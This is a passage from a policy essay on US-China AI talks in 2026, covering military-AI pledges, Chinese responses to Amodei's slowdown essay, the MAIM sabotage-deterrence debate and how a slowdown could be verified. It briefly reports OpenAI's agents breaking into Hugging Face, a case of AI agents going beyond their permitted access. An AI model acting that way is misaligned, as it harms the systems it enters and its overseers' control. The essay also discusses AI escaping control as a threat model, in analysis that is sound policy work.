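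On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. Xi asked for more coordination on AI's security risks and said that AI must always stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the wider summit the United States opposed global regulation of AI.

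The meeting did produce a pledge on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. However, neither government has explained how the new pledge will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

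Nothing the two governments have announced limits how fast either one develops AI, caps compute or allows inspections. They also haven't settled their dispute over chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Bessent says the American lead brought China to the talks, but Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators think Washington asked for them because it feared losing that lead. The record doesn't show which account is right. The talks continued while the lead was shrinking by some measures, and the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. So China was willing to talk without a long American lead or concessions on chips. But the agreements so far have required very little of either side, so they don't show what China would trade for a slowdown.

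Chips may also be a weaker bargaining tool than Americans hope. Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was trying to build its own, AsiaOne reports. If he is right, an offer to sell more H200s would win few concessions from China. Offering more advanced chips would probably win more, but selling them would shorten the American lead.

### Chinese reactions to Amodei's essay

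Chinese officials responded to "We Must Pace the Frontier" two days after its publication, while the two governments were preparing for Xi's visit. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance (Castillo and Chan, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real aim was to hold back Chinese AI (The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026).

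Amodei asked for China's cooperation and for limits on its chips in the same essay, which made his call for a slowdown easy to dismiss.

Despite the reaction, some Chinese leaders have shown concern about AI's risks. Xi has called for human control, and Castillo and Chan report that the head of China's Ministry of State Security wanted a system for managing AI's security risks set up faster.

Chinese state television had already suggested terms for the talks in a late August post. The Center for American Progress describes two: that the countries separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and that the United States prove, including through outside audits, that its rules bind its own companies.

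The Center for American Progress argued that the United States already mostly meets the condition about its own companies. It cited the limits on releases from Anthropic and OpenAI and noted that the government's framework for testing models exempted Chinese open-weight ones. But the framework is secret, so Chinese officials can't use it to check how American companies behave.

### Sabotage and deterrence

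A long lead could also provoke an attack, if China sees it as the "closing window" that Bauschard described.

The best-known version of this argument is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta. The paper argues that a country racing alone to superintelligence threatens its rivals because it could dominate them if it keeps control of the AI and would endanger everyone if it loses control. Its rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project before it finishes.

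They called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs. If that failed, they could openly attack power supplies or cooling systems, and finally bomb datacentres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought MAIM already described the AI powers' position. They wanted to make it more stable by having governments explain in advance what would trigger each step, build datacentres away from cities, and allow some inspection. They also opposed an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence, partly because China would notice it.

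A country may be unable to turn a long lead into lasting dominance, because its rival would interfere first. If so, that could help negotiations, since neither side could expect to achieve dominance alone.

In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney questioned whether rivals would know when to act, whether sabotage would achieve enough, and whether the threat of it would be credible. Researchers at RAND doubted the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, but under MAIM a country would have to attack first, based on spies' reports about an unfinished project. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has never needed perfectly clear lines, and that governments can reduce the uncertainty by talking.

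Sabotage can matter without destroying a project. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and Iran recovered within about a year. A similar delay for American AI companies would be longer than most estimates of their lead over China.

A race could also lead to war by mistake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries may both expect to win. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could find a rival's nuclear submarines or build a missile defence that nothing gets through. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could prevent this, but Rendall and colleagues argue that even unjustified fears could make a country quicker to strike in a crisis.

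An accident could also look like an attack. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, warn that countries could mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, Chinese officials might have treated it as an American cyberattack for days before OpenAI recognised the agents as its own. Preventing such mistakes is the most practical use for the new incident channel, but it works only if a company knows what its agents have done and tells its government quickly.

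### Whether a slowdown makes an attack less likely

A rival gains from attacking if

chance of permanent inferiority × harm from it × chance that the attack prevents it > cost of the attack.

Suppose China rates the harm of permanent inferiority at 100 and the harm it would suffer from attacking at 20, and an attack has a 50% chance of preventing permanent inferiority. China gains from attacking if it thinks the chance of permanent inferiority is above 40%. Suppose also that this chance is 60% if the United States is racing and 10% if it is slowing down. China should hold back only if it is more than 40% sure that the slowdown is real.

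These numbers are invented, but they show how much China's choice depends on what it would lose by attacking. If an attack led to a war in which China lost 50 or more, China would never gain by attacking. If it would lose only 10 from a covert cyberattack, the attack would be worthwhile unless China was more than 80% sure that the slowdown was real. A pause that China only half believes might therefore prevent an open attack but not covert sabotage.

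Spending the lead on safety should lower the danger of sabotage. It narrows the gap, so China has less reason to expect permanent inferiority. It also makes the AI less likely to escape control, which weakens the other reason for sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States improve safety both alone and with others, and think China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

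Lengthening the lead while slowing research could cancel the benefit of the slowdown. If American companies slow their research but Washington widens the gap in chips, aiming for a lead of something like Anthropic's 12 to 24 months, China may suspect that the companies are saving up compute for a sprint.

China would also need some way to check. Satellites can show whether a datacentre is using power, but not whether its chips are training a better model or testing an existing one. Companies could publish their safety research, which would show that they were doing safety work but not that they had stopped their other work. The Center for American Progress recommended that both countries publish their alignment and control research, and said the United States might benefit from doing so even if China didn't.

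Outside audits would be better evidence, and they match the condition stated on Chinese state television. But companies can keep the results of the White House Accord's audits private, and an Illinois law will not require independent audits of frontier models until January 2028, too late for a pause in 2027. Chinese officials might also distrust auditors chosen by American companies, and foreign inspectors would face the sovereignty objection again.

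At present, China's best way of checking for an American slowdown may be espionage, and MAIM relies on it. But American companies would use a slowdown to protect their models from Chinese spies, which would also make the slowdown harder to see. The United States would have to deliberately show China some of what Chinese spies could no longer find. It could start with the Hugging Face attack. The Center for American Progress wanted American officials to brief their Chinese counterparts on the attack and take questions, which would reveal little that METR hasn't already published.
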